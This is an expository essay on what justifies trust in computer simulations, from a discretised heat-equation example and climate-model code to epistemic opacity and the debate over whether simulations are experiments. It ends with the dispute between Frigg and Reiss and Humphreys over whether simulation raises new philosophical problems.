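# Trusting computer simulations, and what carries over to learned models

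## What a simulation is and why no one can follow it

A computer simulation is a program that computes, step by step, the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model of some system, such as a storm, a galaxy, a nuclear explosion or the climate of the next century. Physicists and meteorologists wrote the first ones just after the Second World War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) lists fields that now use them, ranging from astrophysics to economics and medicine. Scientists often turn to simulation where observations are sparse and an experiment would be impossible or unethical. For example, they cannot double the carbon dioxide in the Earth's atmosphere to see what happens. So there is often little to compare the output with, and the calculation behind it is far too long for a person to go through. Since the 1990s, philosophers of science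 have argued over what justifies believing the output under these conditions.

The word "simulation" can also refer to the whole study built around a program. The philosopher Eric Winsberg calls this a "simulation study", and it includes choosing a model, programming it, visualizing the results and arguing for conclusions. This wider sense matters because errors can enter at any of these steps, including those outside the program.

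### From a physical law to a result

Heat spreading along a metal bar is about the simplest example that includes every step in the chain. An aluminium bar 8 centimetres long starts at 0 °C throughout. A heater brings one end to 100 °C and keeps it there, while ice keeps the other end at 0 °C. How warm is the bar 2 centimetres from the heater two seconds later?

The chain starts with physical laws. Energy is conserved, and heat flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to how steeply the temperature falls (Fourier's law). An error can enter here if a law does not hold for the case being simulated. For example, Fourier's law works well for an ordinary bar but breaks down in extremely thin films.

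Together the two laws give a differential equation, which ties the rate at which temperature changes in time to its profile along the bar:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

Here T is temperature, t is time, x is distance along the bar, and α measures how quickly temperature differences even out in the material, about 1 square centimetre per second for aluminium. According to the equation, a point warms when it is cooler than the average of its surroundings, and the bigger the gap, the faster it warms. Even this equation simplifies the real bar by treating it as a line, giving α the same value at every temperature and assuming that no heat escapes through the sides. These are errors of idealisation, which more careful computing cannot remove.

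The equation covers every point of the bar at every instant, and a computer can only handle a finite list of numbers. Discretisation replaces the continuous equation by arithmetic on a grid of points and time steps. With five points 2 centimetres apart and steps of one second, the equation turns into an update rule:

new T(i) = T(i) + r × [T(i−1) − 2T(i) + T(i+1)]

The letter i numbers the points, and r is α times the time step divided by the square of the spacing, which here is 1 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. In the first step, the point at 2 centimetres goes to 0 + 0.25 × (100 − 0 + 0) = 25, and the points beyond it stay at zero because their neighbours are also at zero. In the second step, the point at 2 centimetres goes to 25 + 0.25 × (100 − 50 + 0) = 37.5, and the point at 4 centimetres goes to 0 + 0.25 × (25 − 0 + 0) = 6.25.

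| Temperature (°C) | 0 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm | 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 s | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 s | 100 | 37.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact solution, 2 s | 100 | 31.7 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

Unlike most equations that need simulation, this one is easy to solve exactly with pen and paper. The gap between 37.5 and 31.7 is discretisation error. It arises even when nothing malfunctions, because heat on this grid can move only one point per step, so the coarse arithmetic gets the spread slightly wrong. Halving the spacing and cutting the time step to a quarter of a second brings the answer down to 33.2, but takes 56 updates instead of 6. Steps that are too long for the grid cause much larger errors. With four-second steps, r is 1, and the third step puts the point at 2 centimetres at 200 °C, twice as hot as the heater.

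Next a programmer turns the rule into code, which can introduce bugs. A common one is to overwrite each old temperature as soon as the new one is ready, so that the next point along is calculated from its neighbour's new value instead of the old one. After one step, that program gives the plausible figures 100, 25, 6.25, 1.56 and 0, where the rule gives 100, 25, 0, 0 and 0.

A run is one execution of the code on one machine. The machine keeps a limited number of digits and rounds nearly everything, and a different compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) may add the same numbers in a different order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a simulation in the narrow sense is one implementation on one computer with one compiler, because changing any of these can change the results. These rounding errors are negligible for the bar, but in a simulated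 atmosphere they grow until two runs that started almost identical show different weather.

*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) distinguishes between a simulation's output, outcome and result. The output is bare data, such as the number 0.44. The outcome is that number read as a fact about the model, in which the sea rises by 0.44 metres. The result is what scientists conclude about the actual sea. A mistake with the output may be as simple as a wrong unit or a misleading colour scale. Scientists can also misinterpret a simulation by attributing to the world something that is true only of the model. For example, anyone who reports that the real aluminium bar reached 37.5 °C has mistaken a discretisation error for a fact about the bar.

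### A global climate model

A climate model has the same chain, with far more parts. Its atmosphere module divides the air into boxes, using a horizontal grid around the globe and layers above each grid cell. Over successive generations of models, the horizontal spacing has shrunk from tens of degrees to around a quarter of a degree, according to *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). A quarter of a degree is about 28 kilometres at the equator.

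Bertagna and Donahue (2025), in *Writing a complex atmosphere model, for a complex group of people*, divide the atmosphere code of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, into two parts, which they call the dynamics and the physics. The dynamics solves the equations of fluid motion on a rotating sphere by discretisation, much as in the bar. The physics approximates everything the dynamics cannot resolve: droplets forming and raining out, turbulence, and sunlight and heat radiation passing through the air.

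Clouds are the standard example. A single cloud may be a few hundred metres across, too small for a grid of 28-kilometre cells to represent. Modellers instead use a parameterisation, a simplified formula that stands in for processes too small or complex for the grid. One simple kind calculates how much of a cell is cloudy from the cell's average humidity. Cloud cover is zero below some threshold, then rises smoothly until it is complete at saturation. No law of physics fixes the threshold, so modellers pick it within a plausible range, often by tuning, which means adjusting it until the output matches chosen observations.

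A finer grid removes some of these formulas, but not all. Bertagna and Donahue's team built a version of E3SM with a grid spacing of 3.25 kilometres, fine enough to compute large storm clouds directly. This let them drop the formula for deep convection, which matters because they name convection formulas as the main source of uncertainty about climate change. Their version still uses formulas for droplets, small-scale turbulence and radiation.

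Besides the atmosphere, a climate model has modules for the ocean, land and sea ice, and software called the coupler that passes heat and water between the components. Alexander and Easterbrook (2015), in *The software architecture of climate models*, analyzed the source code of eight models. The atmosphere was the largest component in all six of the full global models. Three European models nested land inside the atmosphere and sea ice inside the ocean, while two American ones kept every component separate and linked them through the coupler. Modelling groups also borrow code from each other. The University of Victoria in Canada, for instance, took its ocean code from an ancestor of the ocean component in a US government model, and much of its land code from Britain's Hadley Centre.

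The length of such a program depends on how one counts. Alexander and Easterbrook left out every option that a given run did not use and reported hundreds of thousands of lines. Complete packages are longer. Hotz (2022), in *Climate Scientists Encounter Limits of Computer Models, Bedeviling Policy*, described an international group that reworked 2.1 million lines of climate code, largely to improve how it represented clouds.

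The number people most often want from a climate model is climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming, in kelvin, that the model gives for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The full warming takes centuries because the ocean warms slowly. Sensitivity results from all the parts of the model acting together, rather than being entered by hand, and it depends heavily on how the clouds respond.

Climate centres build their models differently, so their answers differ. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995, exists to make those answers comparable. The centres run a common set of experiments with the same inputs and put the output in a shared archive. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change draw heavily on this archive. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expected more than 30 centres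 to contribute a total of over five million gigabytes of data to the seventh phase. By November 2026 modellers were meeting to discuss early results (EERIE, *All things CMIP7*, 2026).

### Simulations without differential equations

An agent-based simulation starts from local rules instead of a differential equation. The programmer gives each of many individuals its own rules and lets them interact. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put agents of two colours on a chessboard and had them prefer neighbours of their own colour. Even mild preferences produced a fully segregated board. Where the chain for the bar began with Fourier's law, the chain for such a model begins with assumptions about behaviour, which usually have no established theory behind them.

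A Monte Carlo simulation uses random numbers to compute something that need not be random. For example, if points are scattered at random over a square, the share that lands inside the largest circle that fits in the square comes close to π/4. The estimate is poor with few points and improves slowly as more are added. Some philosophers refuse to call this simulation because the scattered points do not imitate any system that anyone wants to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the program simulates an imaginary process, the scattering, whose outcome happens to be useful for studying something else.

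### Epistemic opacity

Anyone can check the two steps of the bar by hand. Nobody can do that for a climate model, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave this condition its name. By the definition of Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. Opacity is thus relative to an agent and a time. The sea-ice code may be clear to the specialist who wrote it and opaque to a colleague across the corridor, and less opaque to that colleague after a month of reading. (Humphreys reserves the term "essential opacity" for the stronger case in which X, given X's nature, could never know all the elements.)

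Beisbart finds the definition unclear about what counts as a relevant element. If the whole run counts as one element, "solve these equations approximately", then a scientist knows it well enough and nothing is opaque. If every addition counts as an element, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. To fix this, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek propose calling a simulation opaque when people cannot check its correctness by hand. Beisbart accepts that most simulations are opaque in this sense but thinks it leaves something out, and proposes measuring opacity by how hard it is for people to know and understand why the outcomes arise. That makes opacity a matter of degree, which seems right. A person might check every sum in a small program and still have no idea why it gives the answer it does.

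The most obvious source of opacity is the number of steps. On E3SM's 3.25-kilometre grid, each variable has about 7.2 billion values. A person who updated one value per second would need about 228 years to move a single variable, such as temperature, forward by one time step. Humphreys also mentions the speed of the machine, but this matters less because, as Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, and people can still inspect it afterwards.

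Creel also distinguishes between knowing the algorithm, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run on particular hardware and data. A person can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Someone who fully understood the update rule for the bar could still miss the overwriting bug, because the bug is in the code, not the rule.

Because climate models have many authors, some knowledge of the code is lost. Hundreds of people developed E3SM, and it contains fragments from several decades. Bertagna and Donahue write of the older code that "nobody has a good understanding of all of it". A question about it gets passed from one person to a second and then to a third, who retired long ago. Some fragments remained years after anyone had last used them. Others had names like "jt2slv", from when Fortran, the language of most climate models, limited the length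 of a line. For certain parts, the team found people who knew how to use the code but not how it worked or why it was written that way.

Outsiders are even worse off, because they often cannot get the code. García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel (2026), in *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models*, tried to collect the source code of the models in CMIP and obtained it for 59 of 262. They obtained none from the first two phases, because no one had preserved that code. They also explain that old layers of code persist because the programs often run to millions of lines and embody a large investment by many institutions, so developers extend them and seldom rewrite them.

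### Learned models

A learned model gets its rule from data. It is usually a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the network examples with known answers, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The developers hold back some examples, called test data, to check how well the network does on cases it was not fitted to. For example, the update rule for the bar makes each new temperature a weighted sum of three old ones, with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Someone who had only the printouts of many runs, and didn't know Fourier's law, could treat the three weights as parameters and train them, and they would settle at the same values. A physicist could recognise the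 law from those three parameters, but there is generally nothing to recognise in millions of them, even though each one can be read. The source code also no longer fully determines how the model behaves, since behaviour may depend on the training data too, as García-Rodríguez and colleagues note of learned components in climate models.

A scientist may read every line of a program, or every parameter of a network, and still be unable to retrace how it produced a given number. What justifies believing an output that no one can check by hand?

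## Whether a simulation is an experiment

One possible reason to trust a simulation is that running it is a way of doing an experiment, and experiments are a standard way to justify beliefs about the world. Scientists often describe simulations as experiments, calling their runs "numerical experiments" and the output "data". The comparison goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. When he promoted computers for physics, he noted that researchers did many difficult experiments merely to find facts they should have been able to derive from theory.

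This answer combines two claims that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates. The identity thesis is that computer simulations literally are experiments. The dependence thesis is that if they are experiments, that is a reason to believe the hypotheses they support. It is a good reason in the weak version, the best reason in the strong version, and the only reason in the strongest. The identity thesis could be true without the dependence thesis, because simulations might count as experiments in a sense that doesn't make them more credible. Simulations might also deserve belief for reasons that have nothing to do with experiments.

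### The case for identity

*Are computer simulations experiments?* (Beisbart, 2017) argues against identifying simulations with experiments, but first lists several resemblances. In both, scientists set up starting conditions, wait for a result they often fail to foresee, and then check that it is not an artefact of their method. Results from both can also appear on the same graph, as when neuroscientists plot the firing rates of simulated neurons next to measured ones.

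In *Simulated Experiments*, Winsberg (2003) adds that solving equations by computer yields many numbers instead of a formula. To find a general pattern in them, scientists need statistics, images and many runs at different settings, much as they would in a laboratory. The philosopher R. I. G. Hughes had given the images more importance, arguing that genuine simulations differ from mere calculations because they imitate the system and scientists describe their results realistically. Winsberg objects that anyone can add lifelike graphics to a plain calculation of planetary orbits.

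If a simulation is an experiment, however, and doesn't merely resemble one, it must be an experiment on something. One candidate is the computer, which Hughes and other philosophers treated as a physical object that the scientist manipulates. Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe developed this idea in the most detail in 2001, writing about atmospheric models. They required certain formal relations between the physical system, a base model of it, and the computer running the program. Roughly, the states of all three must correspond, and must keep corresponding as they change. They argued that a simulation that meets this condition can serve "as an instrument for probing or detecting real world phenomena".

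Few real simulations meet the condition. Even the simulation of the aluminium bar fails it on a strict reading, because of the discretisation error. In other programs, programmers depart from the physics on purpose. In simulations of supersonic flow, for instance, important effects around a shock wave are too small for any practical grid to resolve, so programmers add assumptions that contradict the theory of fluids. Norton and Suppe could require only an approximate correspondence, but then someone has to show that it is close enough, which is what the appeal to experiment was supposed to establish.

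The philosopher Wendy Parker does not require such a correspondence. She defines an experiment as an investigation in which someone intervenes on a system and observes how its properties change. Someone who programs a computer, starts it and reads the output does this, so Parker counts a simulation study as an experiment on the programmed computer.

Beisbart replies that scientists usually don't observe the computer. An astronomer may read 1.2 on a printout and take it to be the surface temperature of a simulated star in some unit. The astronomer generally doesn't know what state of the processor produced the number, and on a shared network may not even know which machine ran the simulation. This reply depends on what counts as observing a computer, since a defender of Parker could say that the printout is part of the machine.

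Even if Parker is right that a simulation is an experiment on a computer, it is first evidence about that computer. In *Computer simulations as experiments*, Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert argue that the machine's physical nature does not explain why simulations yield information about storms or stars. They look for the explanation in what the machine's states represent. If they are right, the most defensible form of the identity thesis does not support the dependence thesis.

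Beisbart explains the resemblances differently, proposing that many simulations model possible experiments. No one can set up a young universe with slightly uneven matter and watch galaxies form, but a cosmologist can compute what would happen. The proposal fits well with how scientists use simulations, and it leaves open whether the model is any good.

### Controlling the real thing

Many people think it is misguided to compare simulations to experiments. In a 1999 textbook on simulation for social scientists, Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch wrote that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, such as the chemicals in a chemistry experiment, whereas in a simulation "one is experimenting with a model rather than the phenomenon itself".

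*A tale of two methods* (Winsberg, 2008) tests whether a simulation is an experiment by imagining two physicists who study how fluids interact at supersonic speeds. One sends shock waves through a tank of fluid, and the other programs a computer. Both want to learn about the jets of gas that form near black holes, which neither can control. In this debate, the jet is called the target of both studies, and the tank and the computer are called their objects, the things the researchers manipulate. A study has internal validity if it yields correct conclusions about its object, undisturbed by outside interference. It has external validity if those conclusions also hold for the target. Both physicists have to argue for external validity, as Gregor Mendel had to when he drew conclusions about heredity in general from pea plants.

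Winsberg also denies that anyone experiments on a model in Gilbert and Troitzsch's sense. Such a model is abstract, whereas a programmer changes the physical state of a machine.

The example of the jets doesn't remove every difference between simulations and experiments. Beisbart points out that some experiments involve no inference to another kind of system. In 1887, for example, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium then thought to carry light, and their apparatus did not stand in for anything else. Also, the physicist with the tank has learned how a real fluid behaves even if the conclusions about black holes are wrong, while a programmer who is wrong about black holes may have learned only about a program. So Gilbert and Troitzsch were right about some experiments, though not about the many that aim to learn about something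 outside the laboratory.

### Sharing material with the target

Francesco Guala and Mary Morgan, who both write about experiments in economics, accept that experiments and simulations both use stand-ins for their targets. In an experiment, they argue, the stand-in is made of the same material as the target, so the same causes operate in both, while a simulation shares only the target's abstract form. Participants in a laboratory market are people, like traders outside it. A tank used to study fluid flow contains fluid, but a computer simulating that flow is made of silicon and wire. Morgan writes that "ontological equivalence provides epistemological power", meaning that the shared material makes inferences from experiments stronger.

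This is attractive because an experimenter can expect two samples of the same material to behave alike without knowing how the material works, which Guala calls black-boxing. A programmer has to write down how the material works in order to simulate it.

But shared material is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good inference. When engineers simulate silicon devices on silicon computers, the shared material is irrelevant, because the program would run equally well on a gallium arsenide computer. Roush (2017) notes in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation* that a tyre and a ball can both be rubber and behave quite differently. Winsberg argues that if an investigation counts as an experiment only when its object actually shares the relevant causes with the target, then no experiment can lack external validity. Under that definition, Galileo and a critic who doubted that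 a moving ship resembles a moving Earth would also have had to disagree about whether dropping a weight from the ship's mast was an experiment.

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, describes a case in which researchers used one object to study two targets. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and let them evolve in flasks. After 10,000 generations, mutation rates in three of them had risen about a hundredfold. Lenski's colleagues inferred that the same mechanism could raise mutation rates in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, and the close kinship between these bacteria clearly supports that inference. His group also found that average cell size grew in jumps separated by long pauses, and suggested that rare beneficial mutations might explain similar jumps in the fossil record. This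 second inference relies on constant environments and the rarity of beneficial mutations, and hardly at all on what the fossil organisms were made of.

Parker concludes that an object has to resemble its target in the respects that matter to the question, and that shared material is only one way to achieve this. That seems right, but it does not explain how anyone can know that the resemblance holds. Winsberg argues that experiments and simulations differ in how researchers justify the claim that it does. The physicist with the tank argues that the tank and the jet are the same kind of system. The programmer instead argues from reliable principles for building models of the target: the theory of fluids, physical intuition about which effects are small, and computational techniques that have worked before. Experimenters also use models, but mainly to support internal validity by showing that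 nothing has disturbed the apparatus.

On this view, neither simulation nor experiment is better in general. But Winsberg grants that experiments come first in another sense, because people learned which principles to trust through a long history of experiment and observation.

### Surprise and confounding

Another of Morgan's arguments for experiments is that they can "confound" economists as well as "surprise" them. Participants in a laboratory market are free to behave in ways that no economist has thought of. A simulation can only surprise economists, because they can always trace its behaviour back to what they built into it.

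Parke thinks simulations surprise researchers more deeply than this suggests. One of her examples is Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete for a computer's resources. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the mutants that did better there. The population adapted anyway, because some programs had evolved to perform worse on the inputs used in the test environment and so were not deleted.

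Parke compares such unexpected behaviour with the discovery of hidden mechanisms. When the geneticist Barbara McClintock studied the mottled patterns of maize, she found that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another, which biologists had believed impossible. Parke argues that simulations can also contain hidden mechanisms of a sort, since simple rules for agents gathering sugar on a grid turn out to generate migrations and unequal wealth. She concedes that studies of material systems are much better placed to reveal molecular mechanisms.

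This concession matters more than Parke allows. The Avida result followed from rules that the researchers had written, though none of them foresaw it. McClintock's moving genes contradicted what geneticists believed, and a program based on those beliefs would have kept every gene in its place. The philosopher Adrian Currie defends Morgan along these lines. He defines surprise by the progress it brings instead of by how anyone feels, and holds that experiments are distinctive when the surprise comes from bringing theory into contact with the world. Parke is still right that a capacity for surprise is not a general measure of quality, because someone testing a precise hypothesis works hard to remove hidden influences.

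### What an experimenter need not know

Roush builds on the point about hidden mechanisms to argue that experiment is superior to simulation. She rejects shared material as the reason. She compares the two methods on the same question, with equal skill and the same background knowledge, instead of making the usual comparison between a good simulation and whatever experiment is feasible.

Her main example is the scattering of alpha particles. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, working with Ernest Rutherford, fired these heavy, positively charged particles at thin metal foils and found that a few bounced back. Physicists knew that atoms contained light, negative electrons and an equal amount of positive charge, but not how the positive charge was distributed. J. J. Thomson's popular model spread this charge evenly through the atom. In 1911 Rutherford explained the scattering by proposing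 that the positive charge was concentrated in a tiny nucleus.

Suppose someone in 1909 had used a modern computer to simulate the scattering. The programmer would have had to choose a model of the atom, and the result would have depended on that choice. If the charge is spread over a sphere about as large as a gold atom is now known to be, a single atom deflects a fast alpha particle by a few hundredths of a degree at most. An atom with the same charge concentrated in a nucleus can send the particle straight back. An arbitrary choice would have made the output meaningless, and running both models would have shown only what each hypothesis implies. Geiger and Marsden did not have to choose, because they used real gold, which had the right distribution of charge, whatever that was.

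The advantage holds under two conditions. An unknown property must affect the result without being needed to interpret it, and the sample must belong to a kind whose members share that property. Gold is such a kind, since all gold atoms have the same structure apart from differences between isotopes. Manufactured products can be too. Buyers can learn about a tyre model from a road test of a few tyres, even if the rubber's composition is a trade secret.

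Roush's argument is convincing, but it covers a narrow range of cases. She accepts that a simulation can be just as good as an experiment if scientists already know everything that affects the answer. Parke's example is the angle between chemical bonds after one atom replaces another in a familiar molecule. The ideal experiment is also often unavailable. When Roush wrote, experimenters could not follow a folding protein atom by atom through its fastest stages, so researchers simulated those stages and compared other outputs, such as folding rates, with measurements. An experiment that tracked each atom would have provided better evidence, had it been possible.

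Winsberg and Roush therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think a simulator needs to know more about how the target works than an experimenter does. Roush calls this a standing disadvantage, while Winsberg replies in effect that scientists now have that knowledge for many questions.

### Measurement and the Higgs boson

Margaret Morrison argues that some respected experiments already consist largely of the same activity as simulations. Physicists put readings from a telescope or particle detector into theoretical models, vary the parameters and compare the resulting values. If simulation cannot yield knowledge about the world because it only compares values, then much of particle physics and astrophysics cannot either.

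The discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012 became the test case. The particle decays almost at once, so physicists look for an excess of its decay products over the background, meaning similar events from other causes. *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, by Boge and Grünke, describes how physicists use simulations to design equipment, guide searches and estimate that background. In 2015 the philosopher Michela Massimi and the physicist Wahid Bhimji argued from the Higgs case that simulations are on a par with experiments as sources of knowledge. Critics had objected that a simulation involves no causal interaction with its target. Massimi and Bhimji distinguished three readings of the requirement for causal interaction and argued that the Higgs simulations satisfied all of them. Boge later more cautiously described simulations as surrogate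 experiments, which scientists knowingly perform on the wrong kind of system because it has a usable connection to the right one.

Morrison is right that physicists could not have interpreted the collisions without simulation, but it does not follow that simulating was a way of detecting the particle. In a search of this kind, physicists simulate what the detector should record if the particle exists and if it doesn't. They could have produced both sets of simulated events in a universe without a Higgs boson. Only the record of real collisions could favour one set over the other. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who regards simulations as instruments, similarly worries that Morrison's comparison may just shift the question, because it leaves open how either practice connects to the real system.

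### Four hard cases

A wind tunnel is difficult to classify. The aircraft in it is a small model, but the air is real. Parke counts wind tunnels as simulations in a broad sense that includes physical models. By Guala and Morgan's standard, the shared air should make the tunnel an experiment and support the inference to a full-sized aircraft. In practice it can get in the way. Engineers try to match the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity:

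Re = ρUL/μ

Here ρ is the density of the fluid, U its speed, L the length of the aircraft and μ the viscosity. A one-tenth scale model in ordinary air needs ten times the aircraft's speed. For an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second, that is 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, where air flows quite differently. Some tunnels therefore use compressed air or very cold nitrogen, which brings the flow closer to the aircraft's even though the gas is less like the air around a real aircraft. Since the engineers rely on a principle to model the aircraft's flow, Winsberg's criterion seems to put this use of the tunnel closer to simulation.

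A wave tank standing for an ocean has the opposite problem, because the water is the same but the causes may differ. Gravity controls ocean waves a metre long, and surface tension hardly affects them. At one-hundredth scale, those waves become ripples a centimetre long, which surface tension mostly controls. The tank can still be a good guide to waves that are long enough for gravity to control them at both scales. In Roush's terms, the tank and the ocean belong to the same kind for some questions but not for others.

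A computer simulation of the solar system shares no relevant material with the planets, yet it predicts their positions better than almost any laboratory set-up could, because astronomers know so well how to model planetary motion. Winsberg uses this example to show that experiments are not always stronger evidence than simulations. The example also illustrates Roush's point about unknowns. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's laws leave about 43 arcseconds of that turning per century unexplained. No simulation built only on those laws could have revealed the discrepancy. Astronomers found it by observing Mercury, and Einstein explained it with general relativity.

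Nearly everyone would call giving a drug to mice an experiment, and mice share much of their biology with people. Parke thinks it is reasonable, for now, to trust such a test more than a computer simulation of the human body, because so much about how a new drug acts in the body is unknown. The inference from mice to humans is still uncertain. Roush notes that critics have challenged how well animal tests predict human responses, and that their accuracy depends on the species and the question. Even a trial on people does not show how every person's liver will react, so researchers need to study narrower groups, such as men of a certain age with or without hepatitis.

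The credibility of each of these four studies depends on the argument that its object resembles its target in the respects that matter, not on whether the study is called an experiment or a simulation. That argument can be weak for an experiment and strong for a simulation. Roush's ideal experiment is not feasible for the climate. Climate scientists may call a simulation run an experiment, but they still have to show that the physical laws, cloud formulas and numerical methods behind it are good enough for the question they are asking.

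## Whether simulation raised new philosophical problems

Long before computers, philosophers asked what justifies believing a scientific theory and how a simplified model can teach us about the real world. Some think the answers also apply to simulations, while others think computers created problems that the philosophy of science was not equipped to handle. The dispute matters for trust because, if simulations raise no new problems, the reasons for believing one are the same as for any other model, plus confidence in the arithmetic.

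### Downward, motley and autonomous

Winsberg (1999), in *Sanctioning Models*, argued that simulation has its own epistemology, or way of justifying beliefs. Philosophers had concentrated on how scientists justify theories and treated applying them as a formality. But scientists can't deduce a storm's behavior from the theory of fluids, because the equations are too hard to solve exactly, so they need a long chain of inferences, which Winsberg describes as downward, motley and autonomous.

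The inference is downward because it starts from accepted theory. A meteorologist who simulates a thunderstorm takes the laws of fluid motion for granted, rather than testing them, and works down to the wind and rain. The steps from the laws to the result need justifying, because a sound law can still lead to a wrong result, as it did with the temperature of the aluminium bar.

Simulation is motley because it depends on approximations, programming tricks and the limits of the hardware as well as on theory. For example, theory does not determine which mathematical function to use for the energy inside a grid cell, so the programmer has to choose one.

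The justification for trusting a simulation is autonomous because we cannot settle whether its result is right by comparing it with observations. Instruments sample the inside of a thunderstorm at only a few places, and nobody has measured the climate of 2100.

Parker objects that this description suits physics better than the social sciences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees. Schelling, for instance, had no established theory from which to derive his model of segregation. Parker also thinks the description neglects a simulation's purpose, since a precise forecast may need stricter justification than a claim about how a class of systems generally behaves. The three features do fit climate models well.

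### The argument that nothing is new

In *The Philosophy of Simulation* (2007), the philosophers Frigg and Reiss agreed that computers had changed science, but argued that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". They called claims to the contrary overblown and divided them into four kinds.

One argument that simulation raised new philosophical problems was that it creates parallel worlds, in which scientists can experiment under better conditions than in the real one. Frigg and Reiss reply that most experimenters also study stand-ins for the systems they want to understand. Humphreys, their main opponent, agrees with them on this point.

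Another claim was that simulation lies between theory and experiment. Taken literally, this would rank simulations above theoretical models and below experiments on some scale, such as reliability. Frigg and Reiss see no such order. A simple mechanical model predicts the stability of the human ankle well, because that stability depends mostly on the joint's geometry, while the walls of a wind tunnel can cause turbulence that misleads experimenters. The claim might instead mean that simulation is a hybrid of theory and experiment, but thought experiments are hybrids too. Humphreys also reads the phrase as a metaphor.

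A third claim was that simulations call for a new account of how models relate to the world. Frigg and Reiss disagree, using the example of a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. Its equation of motion can be solved on paper when the hinge is locked but requires a computer when the hinge is free, yet the symbols for position and momentum mean the same thing in both cases. Humphreys replies that applying a theory requires calculating numbers from it as well as giving its symbols a meaning. Both points seem right, so the dispute becomes whether to believe the calculated numbers.

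The fourth claim, Winsberg's, concerned why simulations deserve belief. Frigg and Reiss note that scientists also build pencil-and-paper models in a downward, motley and autonomous way. For example, physicists can use the liquid drop model, which treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of fluid and includes fudge factors, without a computer. The three features also do not make a result credible. Real-business-cycle models in economics start from an accepted theory, are not derived from data and rely on approximations, yet economists do not generally trust them. Winsberg told Frigg and Reiss that he had instead meant that any future account of why simulations deserve belief must explain these features. They accept this, but say that complex models of every kind need such an account.

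Their central argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Whether to believe a simulation's result depends on two questions: whether the model represents the real system well enough, and whether the computed numbers are close enough to the true solution of the model's equations.
2. These questions are distinct, and each can be treated on its own.
3. The question about the model is an old one, which arises for every model, including those that people solve on paper.
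4. The question about the solution is purely mathematical, once someone has decided how close is close enough.
5. So simulation raises no new philosophical problem about justification.

To support the second step, Frigg and Reiss point out that mathematicians use computers to study objects such as fractals. The mathematicians have to ask whether the computation is right, but there is no real system for it to match.

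### People and machines

Humphreys replies that computational science is new because its methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". From Locke to Kuhn, philosophers treated knowledge as something people acquire with their own senses and reasoning. Now machines do some of the reasoning better than people can, but people still have to judge whether to rely on it. Humphreys calls this the anthropocentric predicament.

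Epistemic opacity is the main source of the predicament. No one ever looks at most of the steps in a simulation. Large teams of scientists also produce results that no single member can check, but each step of their reasoning is usually known to somebody.

This weakens the fourth step of the argument. Whether a computed number is close to the true solution may be a mathematical fact, but how a person can be justified in believing that fact is a question about knowledge when no one can follow the computation and no theorem guarantees the answer. However, Humphreys acknowledges that computer proofs raise related questions, so this problem is not unique to simulation.

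Humphreys also insists on the difference between what people can compute in principle and what they can compute in practice. Frigg and Reiss had imagined a future computer that finishes every calculation instantly, and the philosopher Manfred Stöckler had written that people could in principle work out any simulation without computers. Humphreys calls these suggestions a "philosophical fantasy". A weather forecast that comes after the weather is worthless, even if the deduction behind it is valid. Practical limits also affect the content of science. Chemists can calculate energy levels directly from quantum mechanics only for the smallest molecules, so for larger ones they choose their approximations partly by what their computers can handle.

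Frigg and Reiss could answer that scientists have always preferred equations they could solve. That is true, but it mostly shows that philosophers should have paid attention to practical limits earlier.

### Whether the two questions come apart

Winsberg has two replies. The first is that even if each of the three features appears in pencil-and-paper models, the combination of all three is new. This reply has some force, because the features aggravate one another. For example, programming tricks matter less when there are plenty of data to expose a bad one. But the liquid drop model seems to combine at least two of the features, so this may be only a difference of degree.

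The second, more serious reply is Winsberg's argument that verification (checking the solution) and validation (checking the model) are not separable in practice. For a complex simulation, arguments that the computed numbers are close to the true solution are usually weak. Scientists therefore test the model and the method of calculation together, by comparing the output with what they already know about the real system. They also choose the equations as a compromise between what describes the system best and what a computer can handle.

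Frigg and Reiss answer that two questions can be distinct even if people investigate them together. Keeping them separate is also useful, because a simulation can match the data when an error in the model happens to cancel an error in the calculation, and such a simulation may fail when scientists apply it to something else.

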